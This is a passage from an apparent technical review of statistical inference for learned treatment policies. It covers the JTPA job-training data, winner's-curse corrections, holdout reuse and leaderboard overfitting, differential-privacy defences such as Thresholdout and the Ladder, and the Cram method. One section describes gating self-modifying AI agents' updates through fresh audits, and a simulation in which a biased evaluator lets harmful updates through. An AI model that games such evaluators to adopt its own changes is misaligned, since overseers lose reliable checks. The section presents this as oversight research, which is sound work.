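The standard test case is the US National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) Study, which randomly made two-thirds of applicants eligible for job training and related services for 18 months and recorded everyone's earnings over 30 months. Kitagawa and Tetenov looked for the best linear rule based on years of education and earnings before the programme. They estimated that it would raise earnings by $1,180 per applicant compared with treating nobody, or by $404 after subtracting an average cost of $774 for each person assigned to treatment.

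*Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the analysis with a different method and a sample of 11,008 adults. Its flexible rule allows a separate earnings cut-off for each level of education.

| Rule | Gain before costs | 95% interval | Gain after costs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | $1,285 | $901 to $1,668 | $533 | $120 to $946 |
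| Best flexible rule | $1,338 | $943 to $1,733 | $566 | $160 to $972 |
| Treat everyone | $1,247 | $867 to $1,626 | $473 | $93 to $852 |

The programme appears worthwhile, but there is little evidence that targeting it helps. The best linear rule beats treating everyone by only $38 before costs and $60 after. The one-sided p-values for an improvement over treating everyone range from 0.12 to 0.31. Both classes of rules include treating everyone, so a search would tend to find a rule with a higher estimate even if targeting were useless. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present the consistently higher estimates for the optimised rules as a sign that the method is useful.

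The general regret bound doesn't help much at this sample size. Kitagawa and Tetenov used 9,223 records, and κ is one-third. Even if nobody could earn more than $60,000 in 30 months, (M/κ) · √(v/n) would be about $3,200, more than twice the estimated gain, before multiplying by C.

### Why the best attainable value is hard to estimate

The intervals in the table are computed as if each optimised rule had been fixed in advance. Whether this is valid depends on the number of near ties.

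Suppose a class contains only two rules, with values θ₁ and θ₂. The best attainable value is max{θ₁, θ₂}, which has a kink where the two are equal. When one rule is much better, the higher estimate almost always belongs to it and behaves like an ordinary normal estimate. When the rules are tied, the higher of two independent estimates is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average. More data don't solve this problem, because the bias and the standard error shrink at the same rate. A correction that is right at a tie would be too large elsewhere, and the analyst can't be sure from the data whether the rules are tied.

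If a rule may treat any set of people, the best attainable gain is the population average of max{0, effect(x)}, where effect(x) is the average treatment effect for people with characteristics x. Treating and not treating can now tie at any x. If the treatment does nothing for a large part of the population, all those ties add to the bias, as in the example with 100 groups.

However, the bias becomes negligible in large samples if few people have effects close to zero, which economists call a margin condition. Suppose that 2% of people have an effect within $100 of zero. Making the wrong decision for all of them costs at most $2 per person, averaged over the whole population. If better data narrow the doubtful range to $50, it may contain only 1% of people, and the maximum cost falls to $0.50. Halving the error in the estimated effects therefore divides the loss by four. This means the estimates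 can be fairly imprecise. If their error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the loss shrinks faster than 1/√n, and ordinary sampling error dominates.

Chen, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment*, use this to prove that a simple estimate of the best attainable gain is approximately normal in large samples, with an error of order 1/√n. The analyst estimates the effect for each kind of person, then averages over everyone, counting negative effects as zero. The same argument fails for the share of people whom the best rule would treat, because someone with an effect near zero hardly changes the total gain but counts as much as anyone else towards the share. The error in the estimated share therefore shrinks more slowly, at a rate that depends on how smoothly the effect varies between people. In a typical case, four times as much data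 would divide the error by about 1.7 instead of 2.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar result with a different method. Only the sign of the score affects the treatment decision, so many scoring functions lead to the same decisions and no single best function can be identified. They therefore replace the all-or-nothing loss from a wrong decision with a smooth, strictly convex loss, such as the logistic loss, which has a single best scoring function. They estimate that function with a sieve, a series of polynomials that becomes more flexible as the data grow, and construct a uniform confidence band, meaning one that holds for all values of x at once. In simulations, bands with a target of 95% were valid in 96.5% to 99.9% of trials.

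Chen and colleagues assume that the effect crosses zero at a definite slope, and Liu and colleagues assume that it is non-zero at almost every x. These assumptions exclude the difficult case, in which the treatment doesn't affect a large group. That case is quite possible for job training, and if it occurs, the intervals in the table may be centred too high. The linear rule has another problem. Liu and colleagues prove that the smooth loss leads to the best decisions when the class contains every possible rule, but within a restricted class such as straight lines, it may select a rule that doesn't have the highest value.

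### A Bayesian alternative

Ye's method puts a prior on the whole distribution of the data. In its default form, the analyst gives each record a random weight from an exponential distribution, finds the best rule for the reweighted data, and notes its value. Repeating this 1,000 times produces a posterior distribution for the best attainable value. The same draws give the probability that a particular rule is optimal, or that one class contains a better rule than another. Ye proves that the regret of rules chosen this way shrinks at the optimal rate.

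The posterior doesn't correct the winner's curse. In the JTPA data without costs, the ordinary estimate for the best linear rule was only at the 31st percentile of the posterior, so the posterior median was higher. By Jensen's inequality, the ordinary estimate is already too high on average, although Ye suggests that ordinary estimates may understate the best attainable value. Reweighting adds more noise before each new search. In the example with 25 groups and no treatment effect, the ordinary estimate of the gain averages 0.040 and the posterior mean would average about 0.056.

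This also affects comparisons between classes. Ye reports a 94.8% posterior probability that decision trees with up to two levels of splits can do better than linear rules in the JTPA data, or 91.9% after costs. The trees may really be better, but a more flexible class also fits more chance patterns in every reweighted dataset. In a simulation based on an experiment with subsidised bednets in Kenya, Ye's method and empirical welfare maximization had similar regret.

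### Penalising uncertain policies

Another approach is to change what the search maximises, so that it prefers policies whose value the data can confirm. In 2015 Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims proposed counterfactual risk minimization. In terms of rewards, their method maximises

V̂(π) − λ · s(π)/√n,

where V̂(π) is the importance-weighted estimate with very large weights capped, s(π) is the standard deviation of the weighted rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The justification is an empirical Bernstein bound that holds for every policy in the class at once, with a measure of the size of the class in place of K. In practice the analyst tunes λ on validation data, so the maximised quantity isn't itself a valid confidence bound, and the chosen policy still needs a separate evaluation. On four classification datasets converted into logs, the penalty led to better policies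 than importance weighting alone.

When data are scarce, the penalty can greatly reduce the improvement over the behaviour policy. In the two-action log, always taking B is worth 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the behaviour policy. Suppose λ = 2 and every estimate equals the true value. With 100 records, the method would choose a policy that takes B only about 37% of the time and is worth 0.54. With 10,000 records, it would choose the policy that always takes B.

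Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, set the penalty so that the result is a valid bound. Their method maximises

V̂(π) − q · SE(π),

where q is the sup-t multiplier for the whole class. This extends pessimism, the choice of the highest lower bound, from a list of K policies to an infinite class. The reported bound is valid for the chosen policy with probability of about 1 − δ, even when policies tie. An organisation that needs only a lower bound on what it can achieve therefore doesn't have to assume that ties are rare.

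The multiplier can stay moderate even in an infinite class. In one of their applications, an organisation divides a budget among J social programmes, in any proportions. All the errors come from J estimates, so q is at most √J + √(2 ln(1/δ)) however finely the organisation divides the budget. For eight programmes and δ = 0.05, this limit is 5.3, and the actual multiplier was about 3.2.

For the budget problem, Chernozhukov and colleagues measured a programme's value as the benefit to recipients per dollar of net government cost. Among eight US programmes for adults over 25, a package of employment support services had the highest estimate, 1.39, but its standard error was 1.11. Their method instead put 97% of the budget into Medicaid for single adults, which had an estimate of 1.16 and a standard error of 0.04. The other two applications in the table are programmes for younger people and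 a Kenyan experiment on saving for health expenses, with 625 possible rules.

| Application | Highest estimate: estimated value | Highest estimate: lower bound | Highest bound: estimated value | Highest bound: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult programmes (benefit per dollar) | 1.39 | −2.14 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| Youth programmes (benefit per dollar) | 1.84 | 0.48 | 1.64 | 0.76 |
| Health savings (Kenyan shillings) | 890 | 100 | 587 | 366 |

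Choosing the policy with the better guarantee lowers the estimated value by 16%, 11% and 34%. Part of this drop is probably not a real loss, since the highest estimates are the most inflated. Chernozhukov and colleagues measured the real loss in four simulations based on experimental data. Maximising the bound reduced average regret in two of them and increased it in the other two. In a simulation based on the Kenyan experiment, average regret rose from 16% to 28% of the best attainable value, because the best policy also had the least precise estimate. In another, based on reminders and incentives for vaccination, average regret rose from 8.0% to 8.9%, but the 95th percentile of regret fell from 32% to 13%.

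### Searching for a policy that will pass a later test

Inference-aware policy optimization is for organisations that will test the chosen policy on held-out data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, consider two objectives: the expected improvement over the behaviour policy, τ(π), and the expected z-score in the later test,

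τ(π) / SE(π).

A higher z-score means a better chance of a statistically significant result. The method has three steps:

1. The analyst fits a model on the training data to predict the average outcome of each action and how much outcomes vary.
2. For each possible size of improvement, the analyst finds the policy whose test estimate would have the smallest variance. This produces a range of policies, from the one most likely to pass to the one with the highest expected value, and the organisation chooses one of them.
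3. The analyst evaluates that policy on the test data by importance weighting.

The search is allowed to use the contexts in the test data but not the actions or outcomes, so the final test remains valid even if the model is wrong. A wrong model can still lead to a poor choice of policy.

Bastani and colleagues prove that along this range any gain in expected value lowers the expected z-score. The policy with the highest z-score stays close to the behaviour policy. It shifts the probabilities most for people with large, predictable benefits and only slightly for people whose outcomes vary a lot, so it is usually randomised. The organisation can also use the highest attainable z-score to check in advance whether its test data could confirm any improvement. In simulations, the method found improvements that passed the test in cases where ordinary optimisation failed.

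Choosing the policy most likely to pass the test can sacrifice much of the expected improvement, as an example with two groups of people shows. Switching the first group to a new treatment would raise the overall value by 0.02 (standard error 0.01), and switching the second would raise it by 0.03 (standard error 0.03). If the organisation switches both groups, the expected improvement is 0.05 and the z-score is 1.58, which gives a 47% chance of passing at δ = 0.05. The z-score is highest, at 2.24, if it switches all of the first group but only one-sixth of the second. The chance of passing then rises to 72%, but the expected improvement halves to 0.025.

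CSPI's criterion is the gain multiplied by the chance of passing, which is 0.024 for the full switch and 0.018 for the cautious one. An organisation that cares only about the average gain should therefore still attempt the full switch.

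## How often can the same evaluation data be reused?

A test on held-out data is valid for a policy that the organisation chose without using those data. In practice, few organisations stop after one test. The analyst sees a candidate's score, adjusts the policy and tests the new version on the same records. This is adaptive analysis, in which later questions depend on earlier answers from the same data. It can make the results much less reliable than testing a long list of policies fixed in advance, because the analyst learns something about the random error in the evaluation data from every score and can fit the next policy to that error.

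### A high score from worthless rules

Suppose a website tosses a coin to decide whether each visitor sees advertisement A or B. Half the visitors click, whichever advertisement they see, so every policy is worth exactly 0.50. The evaluation data contain 10,000 records, each with a different context. An analyst can't see the records but can submit any policy and receive its importance-weighted estimate. The analyst takes four steps:

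1. Write 1,000 rules, each of which assigns A or B at random to every possible visitor.
2. Submit them all. Nearly all of them score between 0.48 and 0.52.
3. Keep the 500 or so that score above 0.50.
4. Build a final policy that shows each visitor the advertisement that most of these rules choose.

The final policy scores about 0.60. A record adds to a policy's score only if the visitor clicked and the policy chooses the advertisement that the visitor saw. Among visitors who clicked, the rules that score above 0.50 choose that advertisement only about 50.6% of the time on average, but a majority vote of 500 such rules chooses it about 60% of the time. Neither the vote nor any single rule helps choose advertisements for new visitors.

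The table compares this with picking the best of the random rules.

| Number of random rules scored | Highest score among them | Score of the majority vote | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.518 | 0.532 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.523 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.527 | 0.788 | 0.500 |

A Bonferroni correction for all 1,001 policies still gives the final policy a lower bound of about 0.564, well above the true value. The correction assumes a list of policies fixed in advance, but the final policy depends on which of the 1,000 rules scored above 0.50, so it could have been any of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. A union bound over all of these, using Hoeffding's inequality, has a margin of 0.37, so the resulting lower bound of 0.23 is valid but too low to be useful.

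Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe this method as an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. But an analyst can do the same thing without meaning to cheat. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, give the example of a scientist who measures how each of many variables correlates with an outcome, then combines them into a single predictor. Even if none of the variables has any real connection with the outcome, the combination can easily pass a test on the same data.

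For a fixed list of k policies evaluated on n records, the largest error grows roughly as √(ln k / n). In the adaptive example, the error grows as √(k/n), so doubling the number of scores requires twice as many records to keep the error the same. The number of records needed would grow at the same rate with a fresh sample for every policy, so reusing the data in this way doesn't reduce it.

Two rounds are enough to cause the damage. In the example, the analyst submits all the random rules at once, then the final policy. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) gives an error limit of order √(k/n) for ordinary averages whenever there are two or more rounds. If an organisation can limit the rounds to r, it can divide the evaluation data into r parts and use a new part for each round. Blum and Hardt cite an algorithm based on this idea whose error grows only as √(r · ln k / n).

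### Answers that hardly depend on any one record

The attack works because the exact scores carry traces of individual records. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, limit these traces with differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists developed to protect people whose details are in a database. Let S and S′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set O of possible outputs,

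P(M(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(S′) ∈ O).

With ε = 0.1, replacing one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1.105. This is a form of stability, since the output would probably have been much the same without any one record.

A stable procedure can't overfit much, and a short argument shows why. Suppose an analyst uses the output of M to choose a policy π̂, and consider how π̂ scores on record i. If someone had replaced record i with a new one before running M, the chosen policy would have had nearly the same probabilities, because no probability could have differed by more than a factor of e^ε. But then record i would have played no part in the choice, and the policy's average score on it would have been its true value. As long as scores are never negative,

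average score of π̂ on the data ≤ e^ε · average of V(π̂).

With ε = 0.1 and a policy worth 0.50, the score averages at most 0.553, however cleverly the analyst uses the output.

Two other properties make the definition useful for repeated analysis. An analyst can't weaken the guarantee by processing the output further without going back to the data. The ε values of separate answers also add up, so ten answers with ε = 0.01 each are together differentially private with ε = 0.1, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. For many answers, a more careful calculation gives a total ε that grows roughly with the square root of their number, but it allows a small probability that the guarantee fails.

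An exact average isn't differentially private, because replacing one record can change it with certainty. The usual remedy is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and has exponential tails. If each of the n records has a score between 0 and 1, replacing one record can move the average by at most 1/n, so noise with scale 1/(nε) is enough. The standard deviation of this noise is √2/(nε).

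Adding noise to the scores hurts an attacker more than an honest user. If the website in the example added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each score, a user checking a single policy would still get a reasonable estimate. But the noise would be almost three times as large as the differences between the random rules, so the analyst would keep many of the wrong ones. The final policy's score on the data would fall from 0.60 to about 0.53.

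### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every answer is wasteful if most of the analyst's policies aren't overfitted. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, uses the holdout set mainly to check results from a training set, which the analyst can explore freely. Its inputs are the two datasets, a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. It works as follows:

1. It adds Laplace noise with scale 2σ to T, which gives a noisy threshold.
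2. When the analyst submits a query, such as a policy to score, it first checks the budget. If the budget is used up, it gives no answer.
3. Otherwise, it computes the policy's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
4. It compares the gap between these averages with the noisy threshold plus new noise of scale 4σ.
5. If the gap is no larger, it returns the training average.
6. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one and draws a new noisy threshold.

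When the two averages agree, the analyst learns only that the holdout set doesn't contradict the answer already known from the training set. These confirmations add almost nothing to the total privacy loss, which is at most ε = 2B/(σn). This bound depends on the number of times the averages disagreed rather than on the number of queries. The algorithm can therefore answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of overfitted ones grows more slowly than n².

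A variant uses the budget only when the training average is too high. It would suit an organisation that worries about overestimating a policy but not underestimating it.

Thresholdout's formal guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose an organisation wants 1,000 answers that are all within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence. Even with a budget of B = 1, the constants in the 2015 proof require about 6.9 million holdout records. By Hoeffding's inequality, a fresh sample for every query would require about 2.1 million records in total, and one sample of about 2,100 would be enough if all 1,000 queries were fixed in advance. But for 10,000 queries, Thresholdout requires fewer records than fresh samples do, 8.4 million compared with 26 million.

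Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are "not intended for direct application", and their experiment used smaller ones. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both datasets and had the same sign. From these, the analyst chose the attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set and let them vote on the label.

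With 500 attributes, this classifier's accuracy, averaged over 100 repetitions, was over 63% on both the training set and the ordinary holdout set, but 50% on fresh data. When the analyst could use the holdout set only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01, the classifier hardly overfitted to the holdout set. Thresholdout's reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to about 0.04, because the algorithm returns the training average whenever the gap between the training and holdout averages is below the threshold.

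In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label. A vote of those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout, so the protection didn't hide the real pattern. But the experiment used Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise and settings that the proof doesn't cover, so it shows that the idea can work but doesn't confirm the guarantee.

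### Reporting only pass or fail

An organisation that wants one acceptable policy may not need scores. With Nakkiran and Błasiok's Generic Holdout, the analyst learns only whether each candidate passed or failed its test, not by how much. The analyst may use the rest of the data in any way.

Suppose the analyst stops at the first candidate that passes. Every earlier answer was "fail", so the analyst could have worked out the whole sequence of candidates beforehand by assuming each one would fail. The candidates are therefore in effect a fixed list, and a Bonferroni correction for the maximum number of attempts is valid.

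If the analyst continues after a pass, the next candidate may depend on which attempt succeeded, so there are more possible sequences. With at most s attempts and a stop after k passes, the analyst could test at most s^k different candidates across all possible sequences. By the union bound, if each test has an error probability of p, the chance of approving any bad candidate is at most

s^k · p.

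In the running example, an analyst who allows up to 100 attempts and stops at the first pass needs p = 0.0005 and a margin of 0.066, the same as for a fixed list of 100 policies. The margin rises to 0.088 if the analyst stops after two passes and to 0.107 after three. The same formula applies to stopping after k failures, which might suit a team whose candidates usually pass.

This solves the earlier problem of a search program that has no fixed list of candidates, provided that the program receives nothing from the evaluation data except "fail". It also needs no added noise and works with any valid test, including one based on an empirical Bernstein bound. However, a failure doesn't show whether a candidate nearly passed or was disastrous, so the analyst has to use other data to improve it. An unbiased estimate of the approved policy's value also requires another set of records.

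### The Ladder

Competitions can't stop at the first success, because teams want to see their scores improve. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this case. It stores a team's best score so far and compares each new submission with it. If the new score is higher by at least a margin η, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the team learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement.

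Scores between 0 and 1 can rise by η at most about 1/η times. To describe everything a team has learned, one therefore needs to list only the few submissions that raised the score and the new values. This keeps the number of possible histories small enough for a union bound. With a suitable η, the error in the best score grows as

(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3),

where k is the number of submissions. Publishing every score can instead lead to an error of order √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than √(ln k / n), even for a fixed list. The guarantee is loose at moderate sizes. For 10,000 records and 1,000 submissions, the best choice of η guarantees only that the published score is within about 0.16 of the truth.

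In practice the Ladder did much better. Blum and Hardt also made a version that automatically sets its margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They ran the attack against it in a simulated competition with 4,000 labels. The standard leaderboard's scores were far too high, while the Ladder's bias was no larger than the bias from picking the best of the random submissions. In a random sequence of 1,000 submissions, only about seven set a new record, so the attacker has few rules to combine.

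The protection applies to each account separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant holds M accounts, the number of records needed grows in proportion to M.

### Does reuse do this much harm in practice?

Blum and Hardt also studied a photo quality competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. In it, 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 test cases, and Kaggle kept another 8,400 for the final ranking. If the teams had used that many scores for the attack on a yes-or-no problem of this size, they could have raised a worthless classifier's accuracy from 50% to about 65%. But the top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public cases than on the private ones, by an amount that chance could explain. Replacing Kaggle's leaderboard with the Ladder would have made only small changes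 to the top ten.

One explanation is that people in effect follow the Ladder's rule when they use a test set only to check whether their latest version clearly beats their previous best. They ignore the small differences in score that the attack exploits. The best submissions were also highly correlated and tended to fail on the same cases, which makes it less likely that one came out ahead by luck.

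However, this was one competition, with about nine submissions per team, and Kaggle limits how often teams can submit. Blum and Hardt note that many posts on Kaggle's forums complain that public scores turned out to be inflated. An automatic search also differs greatly from a team that submits nine times. Saito and Nomura's search, for example, made an already good policy significantly worse. An organisation probably runs a small risk if its staff occasionally check a policy on old test data, but it should expect misleading scores if it lets an optimiser query those data thousands of times.

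### The limits on adaptive queries

Computer scientists know fairly precisely how many adaptive queries a dataset can support in the worst case. Hardt and Ullman, in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014), proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries on a dataset of n samples. If the queries are fixed in advance, the number can grow exponentially with n. Steinke and Ullman, in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), later lowered the adaptive limit to about n², which algorithms based on differential privacy can achieve.

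The randomness in these algorithms is essential against an analyst with unlimited computing power. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an analyst can defeat any deterministic method after roughly n · ln n queries. The analyst simulates the method on every dataset that could have produced the answers so far, then finds a query for which any accurate answer would rule out a fixed fraction of those datasets. After enough of these queries, only one dataset is left, and the analyst can write a query that overfits to it. Against an analyst with ordinary computing power, a deterministic method can still handle about n² queries by using part of the data to generate numbers that look random.

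The number of records needed also depends on how accurate the answers must be. The next table shows how this number grows for k queries with a permitted error of α. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues proved the result in the last row in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (November 2026), with a computer-checked proof. The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large, so the last column is useful only for comparing the methods.

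| Method | Growth in records needed | k = 10,000, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, ordinary averages | 1/α² | 400 |
| Adaptive queries, fresh sample for each | k/α² | 4,000,000 |
| Adaptive queries, noise added to averages | √k/α² | 40,000 |
| Adaptive queries, 2026 method | √k/α + 1/α² | 2,400 |

The 2026 method uses the fact that a good estimate of the true average doesn't have to match the sample average. It gives the records adjustable weights, answers each query with a weighted average, and checks the answer privately against other blocks of records. If two blocks disagree, the method adjusts their weights and keeps the new weights, which also improves later answers. Gribelyuk and colleagues show that the blocks with the strictest privacy need the fewest corrections, which keeps the method efficient overall. The result nearly matches the known lower limit, so no method can do much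 better.

If the number of possible records is finite and not too large, slower algorithms can answer far more than n² queries. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) proves a nearly matching limit for this case. But the limits are much stricter when records depend on one another. Cohen and colleagues cite a result that correlated data can support only about n adaptive queries under natural conditions, even with added noise. An organisation with several records from each patient should therefore treat the patient as the unit, as it would when splitting the data.

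All these limits apply to an analyst who is trying to make the method fail, and the proofs usually assume that this analyst knows the true distribution of the data. An organisation's staff have neither that aim nor that knowledge, so they may be able to ask many more questions safely, but no theorem guarantees this.

### Noise for importance-weighted estimates

These methods assume that each record's score lies between 0 and 1. For a policy value with rewards in that range and importance weights of up to W, a record's weighted reward can be as large as W. Replacing one record can therefore move the estimate by W/n, and the Laplace noise needs a scale of

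W / (nε).

W has to be the largest weight any record could have, not the largest in the log, because the definition covers records that might have been logged instead.

The two earlier candidates from the two-action logs of 10,000 records have largest weights of 3 and 100. The organisation wants ten noisy answers with a total ε of 0.1, which leaves ε = 0.01 for each.

| | W = 3 | W = 100 |
|---|---|---|
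| Standard error of the estimate | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| Standard deviation of the added noise | 0.042 | 1.41 |
| Records needed before the noise is smaller than the standard error | 180,000 | 2.9 million |

With W = 100, the noise is larger than the whole range of possible values. Adding records reduces this problem quickly, because the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√n. But Thresholdout's formal guarantee requires many more records as the weights grow. To apply it, the analyst must divide every score by W, which also divides the permitted error by W. The number of records needed is inversely proportional to the square of the permitted error, so it rises by a factor of 9 when W is 3 and 10,000 when W is 100.

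Sequences of decisions require even more noise, because the weights multiply at every step. Capping the weighted returns at c, as Thomas and colleagues do for their lower bound, reduces the scale of the noise to c/(nε).

Stability can also protect the choice of a policy without protecting every score along the way. Cho and colleagues use it this way in *SNPL*.

### AI agents that adopt their own updates

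AI agents increasingly rewrite their own prompts, memories, tools and workflows in response to experience. This creates a constant temptation to reuse evaluation data, and each proposed change may depend on how earlier ones scored. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (November 2026) proposed that such an agent should never be tested twice on the same data. The agent can develop a candidate update in any way, but must freeze it before a separate process draws a fresh audit sample and compares the candidate with the current version. If the agent learns the result and modifies the candidate, the modified version needs another fresh sample.

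Fresh samples remove the adaptivity problem, but each test can still be wrong, and an agent may propose updates indefinitely. With the same error probability in every test, the errors would add up, as they do for DAEDALUS. Lonkar instead gives later candidates smaller shares. If each candidate faces R tests, each test of candidate j gets an error probability of

3δ / (π² j² R)

for the audit and the same again for a second check. The sum of 1/j² over all candidates is π²/6, so the shares add up to exactly δ, however many updates the agent proposes.

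The second check corrects for bias in the automatic evaluator. An evaluator such as another language model may score a candidate higher than its results deserve because of the candidate's style. For each candidate, the check uses a separate calibration sample to compare the evaluator's scores with those from a more trustworthy procedure, such as human judges who don't know which version they are scoring. It then subtracts an upper bound on the evaluator's bias from the lower bound on the improvement.

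An update must clearly improve at least one main objective and must not worsen any protected capability by more than a set tolerance. Lonkar compares protected capabilities with a fixed earlier version instead of the latest one. Otherwise, ten updates that each lowered a protected capability by 0.02 could lower it by 0.20 in total without failing a test.

This takes a lot of data. With δ = 0.05, three tests per candidate and a true improvement that exceeds the threshold by 0.10, Lonkar's conservative formula requires 84,564 observations per test for the first candidate, 158,247 for the tenth and 231,929 for the hundredth. Four-fifths of the observations go to the calibration sample. The first ten candidates would need about 1.3 million observations in total for each of the three tests.

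Lonkar tested the rule only in simulations, with 3,000 runs of ten candidates for each condition. When the automatic evaluator overstated improvements by 0.25, the version without calibration accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 runs, while the calibrated version accepted none. With 5,000 observations in each sample, the calibrated version accepted between 53% and 76% of the beneficial updates, depending on the evaluator's bias, and with 20,000 it accepted all of them.

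In another simulation, the evaluator was much less biased on the calibration sample than on the audit sample. The calibrated rule then accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 runs.

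## Can every record serve both learning and evaluation?

Data splitting uses each record either to learn the policy or to evaluate it. The corrections for the winner's curse use every record for both, but they need a list of candidate policies fixed in advance. An organisation that trains a policy by machine learning has no such list, but would still like to use all its data for both tasks.

Double dipping is the crude approach of learning a policy from the whole log and evaluating it on the same records. According to *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026), this gives valid confidence intervals in large samples if the class of policies is not too complex and there is a unique best policy. Ties and near ties are again a problem, for example when a treatment has no effect on anyone and every rule is equally good. Two recent methods don't need a unique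 best policy.

### The Cram method

Jia and colleagues named their method after cram schools, where students alternate between learning new material and taking practice tests. The analyst randomly divides the records into batches and proceeds as follows:

1. Learn a policy from the first batch, and use all the other batches to estimate how much better it is than the current policy.
2. Learn a new policy from the first two batches, and use the remaining ones to estimate how much better it is than the previous policy.
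3. Continue in this way until only one batch is left for evaluation.
4. Add up the estimated improvements, and learn the final policy from all the batches.

Suppose the organisation in the running example divides its 10,000 records into four batches of 2,500. The behaviour policy chose between actions A and B by tossing a coin, and about half the rewards are 1. The current policy always takes A and is worth 0.50. Each new policy switches some more people to B, which raises those people's average reward by 0.10.

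| Policy | Learned from | People switched | True improvement | Evaluated on | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π̂₁ | Batch 1 | 40% | 0.040 | Batches 2, 3 and 4 | 0.010 |
| π̂₂ | Batches 1 and 2 | 10% | 0.010 | Batches 3 and 4 | 0.006 |
| π̂₃ | Batches 1 to 3 | 4% | 0.004 | Batch 4 | 0.006 |
| π̂₄ | All four | 2% | 0.002 | None | – |

The estimated improvements add up to 0.054 on average, with a standard error of 0.013. If the organisation instead learned π̂₃ from the first three batches and evaluated it only on the fourth, the standard error for the same policy would be 0.021. Cram's standard error is smaller because it measures the first and largest change on 7,500 records. It measures later changes on fewer records, but those changes affect few people, and a record adds nothing to the estimated difference where two successive policies agree. Ordinary data splitting is the special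 case of Cram with two batches.

The sum works because the intermediate policies cancel:

V(π̂₃) − V(π₀) = [V(π̂₁) − V(π₀)] + [V(π̂₂) − V(π̂₁)] + [V(π̂₃) − V(π̂₂)],

where π₀ is the current policy. Each bracket compares two policies on records that neither of them has seen. Batch 3, for example, helps to evaluate the change from π̂₁ to π̂₂ and afterwards helps to train π̂₃. A few lucky rewards in batch 3 may mislead the training of π̂₃, but only batch 4 judges the change from π̂₂ to π̂₃. Each estimated improvement is therefore right on average over many logs, and so is the sum.

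The organisation has no records left to evaluate π̂₄. If it deploys π̂₄, whose true value is 0.556, its estimate will average 0.554. This error is small, but the estimate could instead be too high, since the last update might make the policy worse. Deploying π̂₃ removes the bias but leaves the last batch unused for learning.

As with ordinary splits, reporting the best of several learning algorithms or reshuffles brings back the winner's curse.

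### Why the policy has to settle down

Late updates are hard to measure. With 20 batches, the analyst has only 500 records to evaluate the change from π̂₁₈ to π̂₁₉. If that update switched half the population to a different action, the standard error of the estimated change alone would be 0.045, more than twice that of a single candidate in the running example.

The theory for Cram therefore requires the learned policy to change less and less. Jia and colleagues consider what happens as the number of batches grows and their size stays the same. Let Q_t be the average change in the probability of treatment between π̂_{t−1} and π̂_t. Beyond some point, it must satisfy

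Q_t ≤ K₀ / t^(1+a)

for some constants K₀ and a > 0. The exponent has to be above 1 because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A policy whose changes shrank only as 1/t could keep drifting for ever, whereas with any faster rate the remaining changes add up to less and less, and the policy approaches a limit. That limit need not be the best policy, and it can differ from one log to another, but it must differ from the current policy.

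Some simple rules narrowly fail the condition, though Jia and colleagues call it relatively weak. Adding a t-th batch typically moves an ordinary average by an amount proportional to 1/t. A rule such as "treat people whose risk score is above the average" therefore changes at a rate of 1/t, which shrinks slightly too slowly to meet the condition.

A simple modification makes any learning algorithm meet the condition. Instead of adopting each new policy outright, the analyst mixes it with the previous one and gives the new policy a weight of

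min{1, C / t^(1+a)}.

Jia and colleagues recommend choosing C and a so that the algorithm learns without restriction from at least 80% of the data. With 20 batches and a = 0.1, the weight can stay at 1 up to batch 16 and would still be 0.78 at batch 20. The modification may therefore change little on a single log.

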